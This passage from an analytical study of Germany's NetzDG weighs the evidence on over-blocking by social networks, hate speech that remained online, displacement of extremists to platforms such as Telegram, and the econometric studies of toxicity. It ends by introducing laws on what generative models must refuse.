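For example, someone tweeted that thieves should have a hand cut off, and Twitter deleted the tweet or locked the account. A German court would probably have found the tweet lawful, but it arguably broke Twitter's own rule against abuse, which Twitter may have enforced the same way in countries without a law like the NetzDG. Counting the tweet as over-blocking would require knowing that it was lawful and that Twitter would have left it up without the NetzDG.

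There are three separate questions: whether networks removed lawful posts, whether those posts broke platform rules anyway, and whether the law caused the removals. Even if the posts broke platform rules, the law may still have caused their removal, because a company worried about fines may write broader rules or apply them more strictly.

### The government's finding

In its 2020 evaluation, the German government found no current indications of over-blocking. It pointed out that networks had removed only about 20% of reported posts, so they had not approved every complaint. It also relied on the law's safeguards, such as the rule that a single wrong decision could not lead to a fine.

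The government knew that some users had gone to court over deleted posts or suspended accounts. As far as it could tell, none of these disputes began with a NetzDG complaint. The companies had acted on ordinary reports under their own rules, or on their own initiative. The NetzDG did not provide for account suspensions.

These court cases are weak evidence about the law's influence. If the threat of fines had led a company to enforce its hate speech rule more strictly, those removals would also have appeared in court as ordinary enforcement of platform rules. The government conceded that its data could not show how good the networks' decisions were.

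The government drew heavily on its expert report, *Evaluation des NetzDG*, by Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues, who were more careful about what they could know. They wrote that a clear answer on whether lawful posts were removed would require a comprehensive review of the posts, which was impossible because they had no decisions to check. They instead examined the law's incentives and asked the people affected.

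They argued that a network loses users and advertisers if it gets a reputation for censorship, just as it does if it tolerates hate. They also cited the justice ministry's guidelines on fines, under which a network was not at fault if a post's legality remained doubtful after reasonable efforts to settle it. The guidelines' examples were harsh political attacks, satire on the edge of criminality and questions on which lower courts disagreed. A nervous company would be most tempted to delete such posts, so the exemption should have reduced the temptation if the company trusted it.

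Eifert and colleagues found almost unanimous agreement among experts that the early fears of over-blocking had not come true. None of the networks, surveyed associations or media had reported systematic over-blocking. Eifert and colleagues concluded that, without a full review, the fear was only speculation, and that it was implausible given how closely critics had been watching.

The critics' silence is less reassuring than it seems, because the public hears of a wrongful deletion only if the person who wrote the post complains openly. Someone whose sarcastic comment disappears may just write another one. Many small mistakes could therefore go unreported, although people would almost certainly have noticed a policy of deleting nearly everything.

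Liesching and colleagues object that neither the government nor its expert, Eifert, tested anything empirically beyond individual cases. The objection is correct, and Eifert says so in his report. They also complain that he made almost no use of the official monitor's results. This is less convincing, since only the first of the monitor's three reports existed when Eifert submitted his own in January 2020, and the monitor had tested only whether networks left criminal posts up.

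The NetzDG required networks to keep copies of removed posts as evidence for prosecutors and courts. Researchers gained a right to request data on removed posts only with the amendment of June 2021. A law on generative models could avoid this lack of data by requiring providers to keep a random sample of refused requests, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Outside reviewers could then check how many of those requests the model should have answered.

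### Why a low removal rate settles little

The government's figure of 20% refutes the claim that networks deleted nearly everything users reported, but it provides much less evidence about whether they deleted the right posts.

Suppose users report 1,000 posts. Of these, 100 are clearly criminal and 800 are clearly lawful. The other 100 are doubtful, and a court would find 20 of them criminal and 80 lawful. A network that deletes all the clearly criminal and doubtful posts removes 200, or 20% of those reported. Even at this seemingly low rate, 80 of the 200 removed posts are lawful. A network that judged every post correctly would remove 120.

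Liesching and colleagues make the same objection with a deliberately absurd comparison. If 98% of journalists in Turkey were not in prison (an invented figure), nobody would take that as proof that Turkey respects press freedom. They add that Facebook's removal rate rose from 24% in the second half of 2019 to 38% in the next half-year. The government's reasoning would imply that over-blocking became more likely within a few months. Liesching and colleagues consider that conclusion unfounded because the rate can rise for many other reasons.

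Differences between networks are just as hard to interpret. In 2018 the audio platform SoundCloud acted on 103 of 106 complaints, while in 2019 the petition site Change.org acted on only 9%. SoundCloud may have deleted posts too readily, or the few complaints it received may have been well founded, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

Eifert, the government's own expert, and colleagues had already rejected this use of removal rates to support the government's finding. They calculated that the share of successful complaints at four networks fell from about 18% in the first half of 2018 to 15% a year later. They wrote that this might mean networks left criminal posts up, or that people without legal training reported many posts that free speech protects. They refused to infer from the figures either that users were abusing the complaint system or that the networks' checks were inadequate.

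### Liesching's case that the incentives worked

Because nobody had reviewed the deleted posts, Liesching and colleagues looked for indirect signs of over-blocking. They first considered collecting individual cases, and in a five-hour trial search they found about 30 tweets that Twitter had acted against. One described a neo-Nazi march in Budapest and mentioned the swastikas displayed there. Another gave the bank details of a sea-rescue charity. A third, marked as satire, supported "postnatal abortion" up to the age of 40.

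Some of these actions look like plain mistakes. They show that Twitter sometimes removed lawful posts or punished the users who wrote them. But Twitter had mostly acted under its own rules, and the researchers had looked only for such cases. They accepted that they could learn little from a collection like this about the millions of other decisions, or about the NetzDG's part in them, and did not pursue it further.

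A better test would have had lawyers select many posts for each offence, report them to the networks and record what happened. Liesching and colleagues thought this would be too expensive without public money. They also warned that the result would depend on the testers' legal judgment, since judging insults and incitement involves weighing a post against freedom of expression. To measure over-blocking, the test would have to include lawful posts that an ordinary user might report.

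They settled on five criteria. The table sets their findings beside explanations that do not involve over-blocking.

| Criterion | What the researchers found | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of removals | Mostly platform rules, which are broader than criminal law | Networks checked their own rules first and wanted one standard worldwide |
| Speed | Usually 80–95% of removals within 24 hours | Many cases were easy, or staff finished each case in one sitting |
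| Fines for leaving posts up | None | Networks decided correctly, or the office could not prove systemic failure |
| Use of the law's safeguards | Almost none | Few posts qualified for them |
| The networks' own views | YouTube saw strong incentives to block when in doubt | YouTube wanted a less demanding law |

They argue that lawmakers had expected most difficult posts to need up to seven days, so if networks hardly ever took that long, they probably did not weigh free speech carefully in each case. The Federal Office of Justice wrote a full legal opinion on every post reported to it and said that most were doubtful cases. But those were mainly posts that a network had refused to delete, so they were probably harder to judge than the average complaint.

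At a parliamentary group's meeting in 2019, a Google manager said that once staff open a complaint, they finish it rather than put it aside for a week when they are unsure. Liesching and colleagues take this as a reason to expect hasty decisions, because the 24-hour deadline forces a company to look at every complaint within a day. But a careful team that worked this way could also be expected to decide quickly.

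They are suitably cautious about the lack of fines. Over-blocking would make fines for missed posts less likely, but so would correct decisions. The lack of fines is therefore consistent with over-blocking but is not evidence of it.

The strongest new evidence concerns the two ways in which a network could gain more time for a doubtful post: asking the author about disputed facts, or referring the case to the self-regulation body. The government counted both options as protection against over-blocking. In the second half of 2020 the networks used them as follows:

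| | Posts removed | Authors asked for comment | Cases sent to the self-regulation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,276 | 2 | 1 |
| YouTube | 73,477 | 58 | 8 |
| Twitter | 118,797 | 438 | 0 |

Twitter was not a member of the body. YouTube made about one referral for every 9,000 removals. The government took the rare use of the extensions as a sign that the normal deadlines were workable. Liesching and colleagues rightly reply that a safeguard nobody uses cannot have prevented hasty deletions.

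This does not show that networks deleted posts hastily. Asking the author was useful mainly in defamation cases, where a post may be criminal only if a factual claim is false, and the researchers acknowledge that few of the listed offences raise this question. A network also had no reason to ask about a post that broke its own rules regardless of whether the claim was true. A better test would compare how often networks asked authors with the number of doubtful posts, but most networks did not publish that number.

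YouTube and Twitter supported part of the argument. Twitter told the researchers that there were few obvious cases. YouTube said that the short deadlines encouraged companies to block posts merely because someone had complained, since most of the offences leave room for doubt. Both companies disliked the law, but YouTube's answer is awkward for a company that wants to show it decides carefully.

Liesching and colleagues conclude that there are indications of over-blocking. Their use of the term includes "over-blocking that complies with civil law", in which a company removes a lawful post under a valid platform rule because the rule helps it avoid fines. Their evidence makes it plausible that the NetzDG affected companies' decisions, but they did not count the lawful posts removed and have no comparison with what the companies would have done without the law.

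### What the government told parliament in 2021

In parliament, the liberal FDP raised the disagreement between the two evaluations. It asked the government how it defined over-blocking, what criteria should be used to look for it, why it had commissioned no empirical study and whether it planned one.

The German government (Bundesregierung) answered these questions together in its April 2021 reply, *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*. It described over-blocking as a feared tendency to delete too much and too quickly under the pressure of fines, which would be an unintended side effect of the law. It repeated that networks had left most reported posts online and that the evaluation had found no indications of over-blocking. It named no criteria of its own, gave no reason for the missing study and did not say whether one would follow.

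The government also repeated that removing a lawful post under platform rules is not automatically over-blocking, since the rules may validly prohibit it and other laws, such as copyright, may apply. This distinction is sensible, but the government did not ask whether the NetzDG had led companies to apply those rules more widely, a possibility its own expert had considered plausible.

Requiring networks to check posts against criminal law before their own rules would have helped to separate lawful posts from criminal ones, because their reports would then show how many of the removed posts they considered lawful. The FDP also asked about this, and the federal government said that it did not intend to require it in the NetzDG. It planned instead to make networks report the step at which they removed each post. Those figures show which rule a network applied first, but a post removed at the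 first step, under the network's own rules, may still be criminal.

### Deleted comments in three countries

A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a research project that began at the think tank Justitia, came closer to examining deleted posts themselves. The researchers collected comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and recorded which ones disappeared during about two weeks in the summer of 2023, while the NetzDG was still in force. Legal experts then assessed deleted comments under the relevant country's law.

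| | Germany | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful share of deleted Facebook comments | 99.7% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Lawful share of deleted YouTube comments | 98.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| Share of all YouTube comments deleted | 11.5% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

In each country in the study, about 1% of Facebook comments or fewer disappeared. More than half of the deleted comments in the study expressed ordinary opinions, without insults or hate.

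This is good evidence that large numbers of lawful comments disappeared, but it is not evidence that Facebook and YouTube removed them. The researchers could not see whether the platform, the newspaper or politician who ran the page, or the commenter had deleted a comment. A comment can also disappear because its author closes their account.

A lawful share of 99.7% among deleted comments is not surprising, because so few comments are criminal. Suppose a page has 100,000 comments, 100 of them criminal, and users delete 1,000 of their own comments for reasons unrelated to legality. On average, one deleted comment will be criminal, so 99.9% of the deleted comments will be lawful even though the platform removed none of them. To judge the German figure, one would need to know the lawful share among the comments that stayed up.

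The study also does not show how many deleted comments broke platform rules. A comment advertising a dubious investment may be lawful but still break a rule against spam. Many of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions, which suggests that a large share broke no rule against hate speech, but their authors or page owners may have deleted some of them for their own reasons.

Comparing countries is the most direct way to judge the law's influence. Germany had the highest share of lawful comments among those deleted on both platforms, and the highest deletion rate on YouTube, as one would expect if the NetzDG led to over-blocking. But about 95% of deleted comments were also lawful in Sweden, which had no law with the NetzDG's deadlines and fines, so a very high lawful share is evidently normal without such a law.

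Of every 1,000 deleted Facebook comments, three were unlawful in Germany and 54 in Sweden. German users may have written fewer criminal comments on these pages, or software may have removed the worst ones before the researchers could collect them. The two countries' laws also define offences differently, and the pages differed in their subjects and in how strictly their owners moderated. The study covers only three countries and has no figures from before 2018, so it cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the NetzDG.

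### Hateful posts that stayed online

A social network can delete many lawful posts and still miss most of the prohibited ones. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues labelled tweets from a single day in September 2022 and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets remained, including some that openly called for violence. Hateful tweets in German were removed no more often than those in languages whose speakers had no comparable law.

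Moderation may explain little of the missing 20%. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other tweets, and neither more violent language nor a larger audience increased the likelihood. Many of the missing tweets probably disappeared because users deleted them or closed their accounts, as happens with all kinds of tweets.

This result is evidence against the idea that the NetzDG made Twitter remove German hate speech on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that Twitter broke the law, because the researchers used Twitter's own definition of hate speech, which includes some lawful tweets. The NetzDG also required Twitter to act only on complaints, and the researchers could not see which tweets users had reported. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, so the result may not describe its earlier practice. The German sample also contained too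 few hateful tweets to rule out a modest effect of the law.

The official monitor avoided one of these problems by reporting its test posts to the networks, which still left half of them up in the last round. Such figures don't show whether lawful posts were removed, because they concern different posts, though critics of the NetzDG sometimes treat them as proof that there was no over-blocking. A moderator who recognises only slurs will delete a historian's quotation of one and leave up a politely worded call for expulsion. Giving that moderator a stricter threshold would remove more lawful posts without catching the polite call.

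### How users could get a post back

Before the NetzDG, a user might never learn why a post had been removed. The law required networks to give reasons, though the government's draft allowed them to choose from a standard list. Eifert and colleagues counted this requirement as a gain for users, because not every network gave reasons when it enforced only its own rules.

The law did not require networks to hear from a post's author before deciding whether to remove it. In the first half of 2019, YouTube and Change.org asked no authors for comment, and Twitter asked 17. Reddit had six cases in which disputed facts mattered, but did not ask the authors, because the complainants had not answered its questions. Most of the lawyers and associations in the survey wanted stronger rights to a hearing. Eifert and colleagues suggested considering a compulsory hearing whenever a post was not obviously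 unlawful.

Some networks voluntarily reviewed their decisions. One told the evaluators that a second internal check changed fewer than 1% of its decisions. Another said it rechecked about 30% of the previous week's cases but had no figures on how many decisions it reversed. A low rate of change could mean that the original decisions were accurate, or that the second reviewer applied the same overcautious standard as the first.

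Users who could not resolve a dispute with the company could sue it for breach of contract. In an early case, from March 2018, a man had commented on Facebook that Germans were becoming more and more stupid because left-wing "system media" fed them fake news about immigrants. The regional court in Berlin barred Facebook from deleting the comment or blocking him for it. Most appeal courts later accepted that a network may prohibit lawful speech in its terms of service. According to Liesching and colleagues, the Higher Regional Court in Munich also held in 2020 that the user generally has to prove that a sanction was unjustified.

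People who sued to have a lawful post restored also faced a practical obstacle. The NetzDG obliged networks to name someone in Germany who could receive court documents, which spared victims of abuse from serving them abroad. But appeal courts in Berlin and Cologne decided that this rule covered only disputes about the spread of unlawful posts. The German government told parliament that the 2021 amendment was meant to correct this imbalance.

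The Federal Court of Justice ruled on 29 July 2021 that Facebook may enforce rules stricter than criminal law, but only if its terms guarantee a fair procedure. Facebook had deleted as hate speech two users' posts attacking migrants and temporarily restricted their accounts. Under the ruling, Facebook must tell users why it is acting, promptly after it removes a post and before it suspends an account. Users must be able to reply, and Facebook must then decide again. Its terms did not guarantee this, so the clause that allowed the deletions was invalid and Facebook had to restore the posts.

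Facebook could lawfully have removed the posts in these cases if its terms had provided for a proper procedure. The rulings also did not depend on whether the NetzDG had caused the deletions. A count of over-blocking based on successful lawsuits would therefore include some posts that users got back because the procedure was faulty.

The amending act of June 2021 introduced a similar right by statute, the counter-objection procedure. An author whose post a network had removed, or a complainant whose report it had rejected, had two weeks to ask for a review. The network had to let the other side comment and have the case reviewed by someone who had not taken part in the first decision. The government expected this to protect users against over-blocking. The procedure also made a wrongful deletion slightly more expensive for the company, but it raised the cost of a wrongful refusal to delete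 by the same amount, since both sides could object.

The DSA now gives users throughout the EU at least six months to complain to a platform about such decisions, and platforms publish how often they reverse them. The rate varies widely by rule. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored posts in about 12% of complaints about removals for hateful conduct and 55% of those for nudity. These percentages cover only the removals that users contested, so they are not error rates. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, and users complain about 100 of these removals and win 12 times, the platform has reversed 12% of the contested removals but only 1.2% of all removals. Users who did not complain may have agreed with the decision, missed the notice or thought the post was not worth the trouble.

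A reversal also usually means that the platform misapplied its own rules. If a lawful post breaks those rules, a complaint about its removal will normally fail, so even complete figures on reversals would not measure how many lawful posts a platform removes.

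## How users responded: less hate, rewording and moving elsewhere

Far-right users on German Twitter wrote somewhat milder tweets about refugees after the NetzDG came into force, and two teams of economists credit the law with the change. The change is hard to interpret because the researchers saw only tweets that were still online and nothing the same people wrote on other services. Some users may have become less hostile, while others may have reworded their hostility or posted it elsewhere.

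### How to separate the law from everything else

Simply comparing tweets from before and after the law would be misleading. Far fewer refugees were arriving in Germany in 2018 than in 2015, so anger about them might have faded anyway. Economists often deal with this problem through difference-in-differences, a method that adds a second group of people whom the law affected less or not at all. If A is the group that the law affected most and B is the comparison group, the estimated effect is

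(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Suppose hostile users' average score for hateful language falls from 60 to 50 after a law, while other users' average falls from 35 to 33. The method subtracts this general 2-point fall from the hostile users' 10-point fall, leaving 8 points as the law's estimated effect.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups followed parallel trends before the law, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it.

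### Milder tweets about refugees

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". They scored each tweet's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective tool. The score is roughly the share of readers who would find the tweet rude or disrespectful. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41, and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8.

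The researchers compared the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law with all other users. Toxicity among the most toxic users fell by 0.073 relative to the others, or 19% of the earlier average of 0.39. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), toxicity fell by 0.018, or 5%, relative to non-followers.

Part of the 19% drop would probably have happened without any law. Someone who posted only a few tweets about refugees in 2016, all during an angry week, could land in the most toxic quarter of users and later return to a normal tone. The researchers used the "before" tweets to choose this group, so this effect, called regression to the mean, would look like a sudden drop at the date that separates "before" from "after". The 5% figure for AfD followers is more reliable because the researchers chose them by the party they followed, not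 by what they had written.

The timing raises another doubt. The "after" period starts when the law came into force on 1 October 2017, three months before its main duties took effect. A week earlier, the AfD had entered the federal parliament after a campaign against refugees, and the end of that campaign may have calmed the party's followers. But their tweets stayed milder until the end of 2018, which is a long time for such an effect to last. They became more toxic again in early 2019, when a refugee's trial for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl attracted wide attention.

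Both the most toxic users and the AfD followers posted more tweets about refugees after the law. Compared with other users, the most toxic ones wrote less about rape and terrorism, made fewer Nazi comparisons, and wrote more about integration and trauma. This suggests that they did more than replace a few swear words, although the same pattern could appear if Twitter mainly deleted tweets on the more inflammatory subjects.

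### Germany compared with Austria

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared Twitter users in Germany and Austria. Written German is much the same in both countries, and Twitter's own rules applied in both, but the NetzDG covered only what people could see in Germany. Andres and Slivko analysed about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, posted from July 2016 to June 2019 by 1,337 followers of the AfD and of Austria's far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Of these users, 602 lived in Germany and most of the others in Austria.

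The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, from Andres and Slivko's 2023 revision. An "identity attack" is a hateful comment about someone's identity, such as their religion.

| | Germany before | Germany after | Austria before | Austria after | Simple difference-in-differences | Estimate for the same users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 33.4 | 28.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | −4.6 | −1.9 |
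| Toxicity | 45.4 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 42.8 | −5.9 | −2.2 |
| Identity attacks | 59.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 58.6 | −8.3 | −2.6 |

For the last column, the researchers compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones and adjusted for events such as elections and terrorist attacks. These estimates are less than half the size of the simple differences, so much of the simple difference probably comes from a change in who was tweeting rather than from users changing their language.

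The table also shows that Austrian tweets became more hateful on two of the three measures. The method assumes the same would have happened in Germany without the NetzDG. That is questionable, because the FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before the NetzDG's main duties took effect, while the AfD remained in opposition. A party's entry into government may change how its followers talk about migration.

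Andres and Slivko found that scores in the two countries had moved in parallel before the law. They found no effect when they pretended that the law had started a year early, and leaving out the second half of 2017, when both countries held national elections, hardly changed the results. These checks make a chance result less likely, but they cannot rule out an event that happened in only one of the countries at the same time as the law.

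In the 2021 version, the researchers also counted hateful tweets, meaning those that scored above 50. The number of hateful tweets, excluding retweets, fell by about 10% in Germany relative to Austria. In the revision, they raised the threshold to 80 and found an 11% fall in identity attacks, or about one fewer per user every three months. They found no effect on threats in the tweets about migration and religion, and no general effect on what the same users wrote about other subjects.

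It is less clear whether the most hateful tweets became rarer. In the first version, the change came mainly from tweets with mid-range scores, and the number of very hateful tweets hardly changed. The 11% figure in the revision is for higher scores, but a score of 80 was not extreme for these users, who posted tweets above it about three times a month on average. The NetzDG targeted criminal posts, which are likely to be among the most hateful, so a drop in mid-range tweets may be partly a side effect.

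Andres and Slivko also compared users who had been hateful before the law with other users, separately in each country. The hateful users became milder in Germany and, to a lesser extent, in Austria. The researchers suggest that the German law also influenced Austrians, because they saw fewer hateful German tweets to imitate. Regression to the mean could also explain the Austrian result, in which case it would account for part of the German decline too.

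### How average scores could fall when few tweets disappeared

About 80% of hateful tweets stayed online in 2022, which seems hard to reconcile with the law making Twitter less hateful.

Both teams analysed only tweets that had not been deleted, so deletions can lower the average even if nobody writes more politely. Suppose users write 100 tweets, of which 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.3. The average is 0.42. If Twitter deletes four of the 20 toxic tweets, the average of the rest is 0.40, a fall of about 5%. For a fall of about 19%, Twitter would have to delete 14 of the 20.

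Twitter probably deleted far fewer. In a field experiment that Andres and Slivko cite, the economist Jiménez Durán found that 3.5% of reported hateful tweets disappeared, compared with 2.1% of unreported ones. In the example, deleting 3.5% of the toxic tweets would lower the average by less than 1%. Twitter may have removed more in 2018 and 2019 than after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022, but deletions alone probably don't explain the results.

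Both findings could be true if users wrote fewer hateful tweets. Suppose they write 90 instead of 100, and 20% disappear either way. Then 72 remain online instead of 80, which is 10% fewer, although the removal rate is the same.

Andres and Slivko think self-censorship was the main cause. But in an experiment, Jiménez Durán found no sign that users became more careful after Twitter deleted their tweets. Users may instead have reacted to news about the law, or to a calmer tone around them, since toxic tweets tend to provoke more toxic replies. Jiménez Durán and colleagues mention these possibilities and fear of prosecution, but say they cannot separate them.

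The missing tweets may also make the improvement look smaller than it was. Andres and Slivko collected their data in May 2020, so tweets from July 2016 had almost four years to disappear, while those from June 2019 had only 11 months. If hateful tweets disappeared more often than others, the sample understates how hateful the older tweets were.

If people became more careful, some may also have held back lawful opinions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no large increase in discussions of censorship and no retreat from controversial politics. But they note that Germany fell from third to seventeenth in an expert index of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, and say it is unclear whether the NetzDG contributed. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán call for more research on long-term self-censorship.

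### Attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also asked whether the law reduced violence. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes, and compared German municipalities by their number of AfD Facebook followers per inhabitant. They expected the law to have the most effect where many people had been reading the party's page.

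After the law, incidents fell by 1% more for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers, a measure of how much municipalities typically differ. This figure compares municipalities and does not measure the fall across Germany. It is also approximate, because the average municipality had one incident every seven quarters, and the researchers' method of converting counts to percentages is inexact when most counts are zero.

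With AfD Facebook followers held constant, incidents rose in municipalities with more AfD voters, relative to others, so a general calming in right-wing areas does not seem to explain the result. The researchers suggest that the party's success in the 2017 election may have emboldened its supporters.

They then compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose hate crime figures had followed a similar path before the law. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the mix. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of the other countries had passed the law instead, none showed as striking a fall. But with only 22 countries, Germany would have about a 4.5% chance of showing the most striking fall even if the law had no effect. Lithuania made up 55% of the mix, though the result was similar without it.

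These findings do not mean that Germans became friendlier to refugees. The researchers used a survey that asked the same people in 2016 and 2018 whether refugees were good for the economy, culture and their own area. Regular social media users did not become more positive than other people, nor did the AfD supporters among them. The only statistically clear change was slightly negative.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues think the law may instead have made it harder for attackers to find accomplices online. The estimated fall was twice as large for group attacks as for attacks by one person. But they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Among those cases, group attacks were already more common than attacks by one person, so the same percentage fall in both would have produced a larger estimated fall for group attacks.

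### Rewording and coded language

Jiménez Durán and colleagues illustrate the 0.073 fall in toxicity with two sentences. "Refugee scum must be removed from Germany" scores 0.92, while "these refugees should get out of Germany" makes the same demand and scores 0.84. If the most toxic users had only made changes of this size, the study would have recorded about the same improvement.

Even rewording could count as a success for a law against criminal speech. It is usually legal in Germany to demand a stricter refugee policy, but calling a group of people scum can attack their human dignity and amount to incitement. Someone who drops the insult may therefore be expressing a lawful opinion instead of committing a crime. Refugees who read the reworded tweet may also feel less threatened, although its author's aim has not changed.

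Coded language, by contrast, keeps its hateful meaning for those who know the code. A "dog whistle" is a word, phrase or reference that insiders understand and others are likely to miss. A program that scores toxicity from familiar abusive words will probably give such a post a low score, just as Twitch's filter missed most hate without slurs. In both economic studies, a switch from slurs to codes could therefore look like a fall in hate.

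Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, observed this adaptation among German-speaking far-right accounts. For *Escape Routes* (2022), Hammer, Matlach and colleagues collected 253,814 posts from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube between January and May 2021. Some users posted "softer" material on these networks, often with dog whistles, and spoke more openly on other platforms. ISD's *Detours and Diversions* (2022) describes the same split between platforms.

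This is good evidence that some extremists matched their language to the platform. It does not show how common coded language was, because Hammer and colleagues set out to count links, not codes. It also does not isolate the effect of the NetzDG, because the posts date from 2021 and cannot be compared with posts from before the law. The people who wrote them also had to avoid bans under platform rules that applied far beyond Germany. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need experts to decode samples of German and Austrian posts from before and after 2018.

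Andres and Slivko tested for some other substitutes and found that German users did not start posting noticeably more pictures, links or hashtags than Austrian users. But the researchers counted pictures without examining them, so they would have missed a user who replaced holiday photographs with hateful memes.

Users can also turn to live streams and posts that expire, which leave little for a moderator or researcher to check later. Hammer and colleagues saw early signs that extremists had noticed this advantage, but did not measure how often they used it.

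Two of the economists have since suggested, as a policy, using generative language models to soften hateful posts, because deletion may distort debate by removing the opinions along with the abuse (Müller and Schwarz, 2025, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*). Softening would reduce toxicity scores, but a reworded post could still call for expulsion in polite language, so lower scores alone would not be evidence that readers were better off.

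Judging a filter on a generative model by the number of prohibited requests it detects raises the same difficulty. The number may fall because users have given up or because they have found wording the filter does not detect.

### Moving to smaller platforms

Displacement happens when users or content move from a regulated service to a less regulated one. The NetzDG's main duties did not apply to networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany, so extremists could avoid their effects by moving to one of these networks.

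The large networks did not lose users overall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimated visits to seven websites in 36 countries from 2017 to 2019. They compared Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which the law did not cover. They then compared the gap between the two groups in Germany with the gap in the other countries. After the law, the four networks gained 8.1% more users in Germany than expected from this comparison.

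The researchers suggest that many people prefer a network with less hate. They may be right, but the data begin only three quarters before the law, and the 8.1% would also include the effect of anything else that made these networks more popular in Germany than elsewhere. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether people who post hate moved to other sites, because they would not leave Twitter for Wikipedia to do so. If a network with 1,000,000 users lost 5,000 extremists to a smaller rival and gained 86,000 other people, it would grow by 8.1%, and the total would not show that the extremists had left.

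Andres and Slivko looked for departures more directly. Of the German users in their sample, 20% tweeted about migration or religion before the law but not afterwards, compared with 24% in the Austrian group. They conclude that the NetzDG did not drive additional users away. But they drew the sample from accounts that still followed the two parties in May 2020. This excluded anyone who had deleted their account or been banned by Twitter before then, so the test could not detect these departures.

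Christoph Hebbecker, a public prosecutor for cybercrime, had the impression that large networks deleted obvious incitement faster and that it had become less common there. The legal journal JUSTICE (2021) quotes him as saying that his office had no statistics on this. The journal also reports a shift to services such as the Russian network VK and Telegram, where even clearly illegal posts rarely disappeared.

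*The Online Ecosystem of the German Far-Right* (Guhl, Ebner and Rau, 2020) examined the size of German-speaking far-right communities on alternative platforms, and people's reasons for joining communities on Gab, 4chan and Discord. ISD's summary describes these services and Telegram as places where extremists could network and plan actions largely out of sight of law enforcement. The study shows that the communities existed, but not that the NetzDG created them. People can use a small platform and a large one at the same time, and those who join to escape "censorship" may mean a company's own rules rather than the NetzDG.

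To study how the platforms were used together, Hammer and colleagues traced the links shared by 807 accounts that belonged to far-right activists, media outlets, politicians and similar groups. Many account holders stayed on the large networks and used links there to lead followers to less regulated services. Some of the most active users promoted themselves on many platforms at once, while others mainly linked to one.

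Such a user has not left the regulated network, so a count of departures would miss this form of displacement. The user also depends on that network to reach new people. Apart from Telegram, no alternative platform had become dominant by 2021, and individual activists' audiences there were still small. So displacement may reduce how many people see extreme posts, even if it leaves those who do in a group where hardly anyone objects. Hammer and colleagues warn that such groups could encourage radicalisation, but links alone cannot show whether they did.

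### Telegram and private chats

The accounts linked to Telegram more often than to any other alternative platform. Telegram was large, and one person can reach thousands of followers through its public channels, but the authorities at first treated it as a private messaging service not covered by the NetzDG.

The law is only one possible reason for Telegram's rise. According to GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, the biggest far-right Telegram channels grew by 350% in the six months after lockdowns began in 2020. Conspiracy theory channels grew more than those with nationalist, Nazi or anti-Muslim material. The NetzDG had been in force for more than two years by then, so the pandemic explains the timing much better. Some of the new followers may also never have posted hate on a large network.

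*Echo Chambers in Encryption* (Campbell, 2025), a student research poster at Chapman University in California, makes the strongest claim about private channels. Campbell argues that the NetzDG pushed hostility to immigrants from public platforms into private encrypted chats, where it became more extreme and increased support for the AfD. The poster uses data from a survey of 5,119 voters before Germany's 2021 election.

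People who used social media for politics had nearly twice the odds of supporting the AfD, after Campbell allowed for differences in their backgrounds and attitudes. If 10% of other voters supported a party, twice the odds would mean about 18% support among these users. Telegram and WhatsApp had the strongest positive links with AfD support, while Instagram had a negative one. Forwarding political content also predicted support for the party, but more public activities did not.

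This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the NetzDG. The survey shows which apps AfD supporters used in 2021, but not which they used in 2017 or why they changed. AfD supporters may have chosen Telegram because they already held such views, and many people joined it during the pandemic. WhatsApp was already widespread in Germany before the law, so its use in 2021 is poor evidence that people moved there. The category also mixes private conversations with Telegram's public channels, which researchers and prosecutors can read.

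Matlach and Hammer (2024) followed far-right accounts on Telegram and four large networks over a longer period, and looked for platforms used to avoid the NetzDG. But their project began in 2021, so it could not record what happened when the law came into force.

A better test would count how often far-right Twitter accounts in Germany and Austria linked to Telegram from 2016 through 2019. Austria had no comparable law in those years, and the pandemic had not begun. If German accounts increased their links more than Austrian ones after January 2018, this would be evidence that the NetzDG caused displacement. However, researchers would see only public links, not those sent in private chats.

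## What laws require generative models to refuse or block

By December 2026, New York, California, the European Union and China had adopted rules on what generative models may produce. Most of these rules require companies to prevent a particular result but let them choose the method. The most likely ways to comply are training a model to refuse and filtering its output, but few of the rules require either. Only China's standard limits false refusals, in which a model rejects an acceptable request.

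Unlike a social network under the NetzDG, the provider of a generative model is responsible for text or images its own system produces, usually without a prior complaint.

### New York's list of unsafe features

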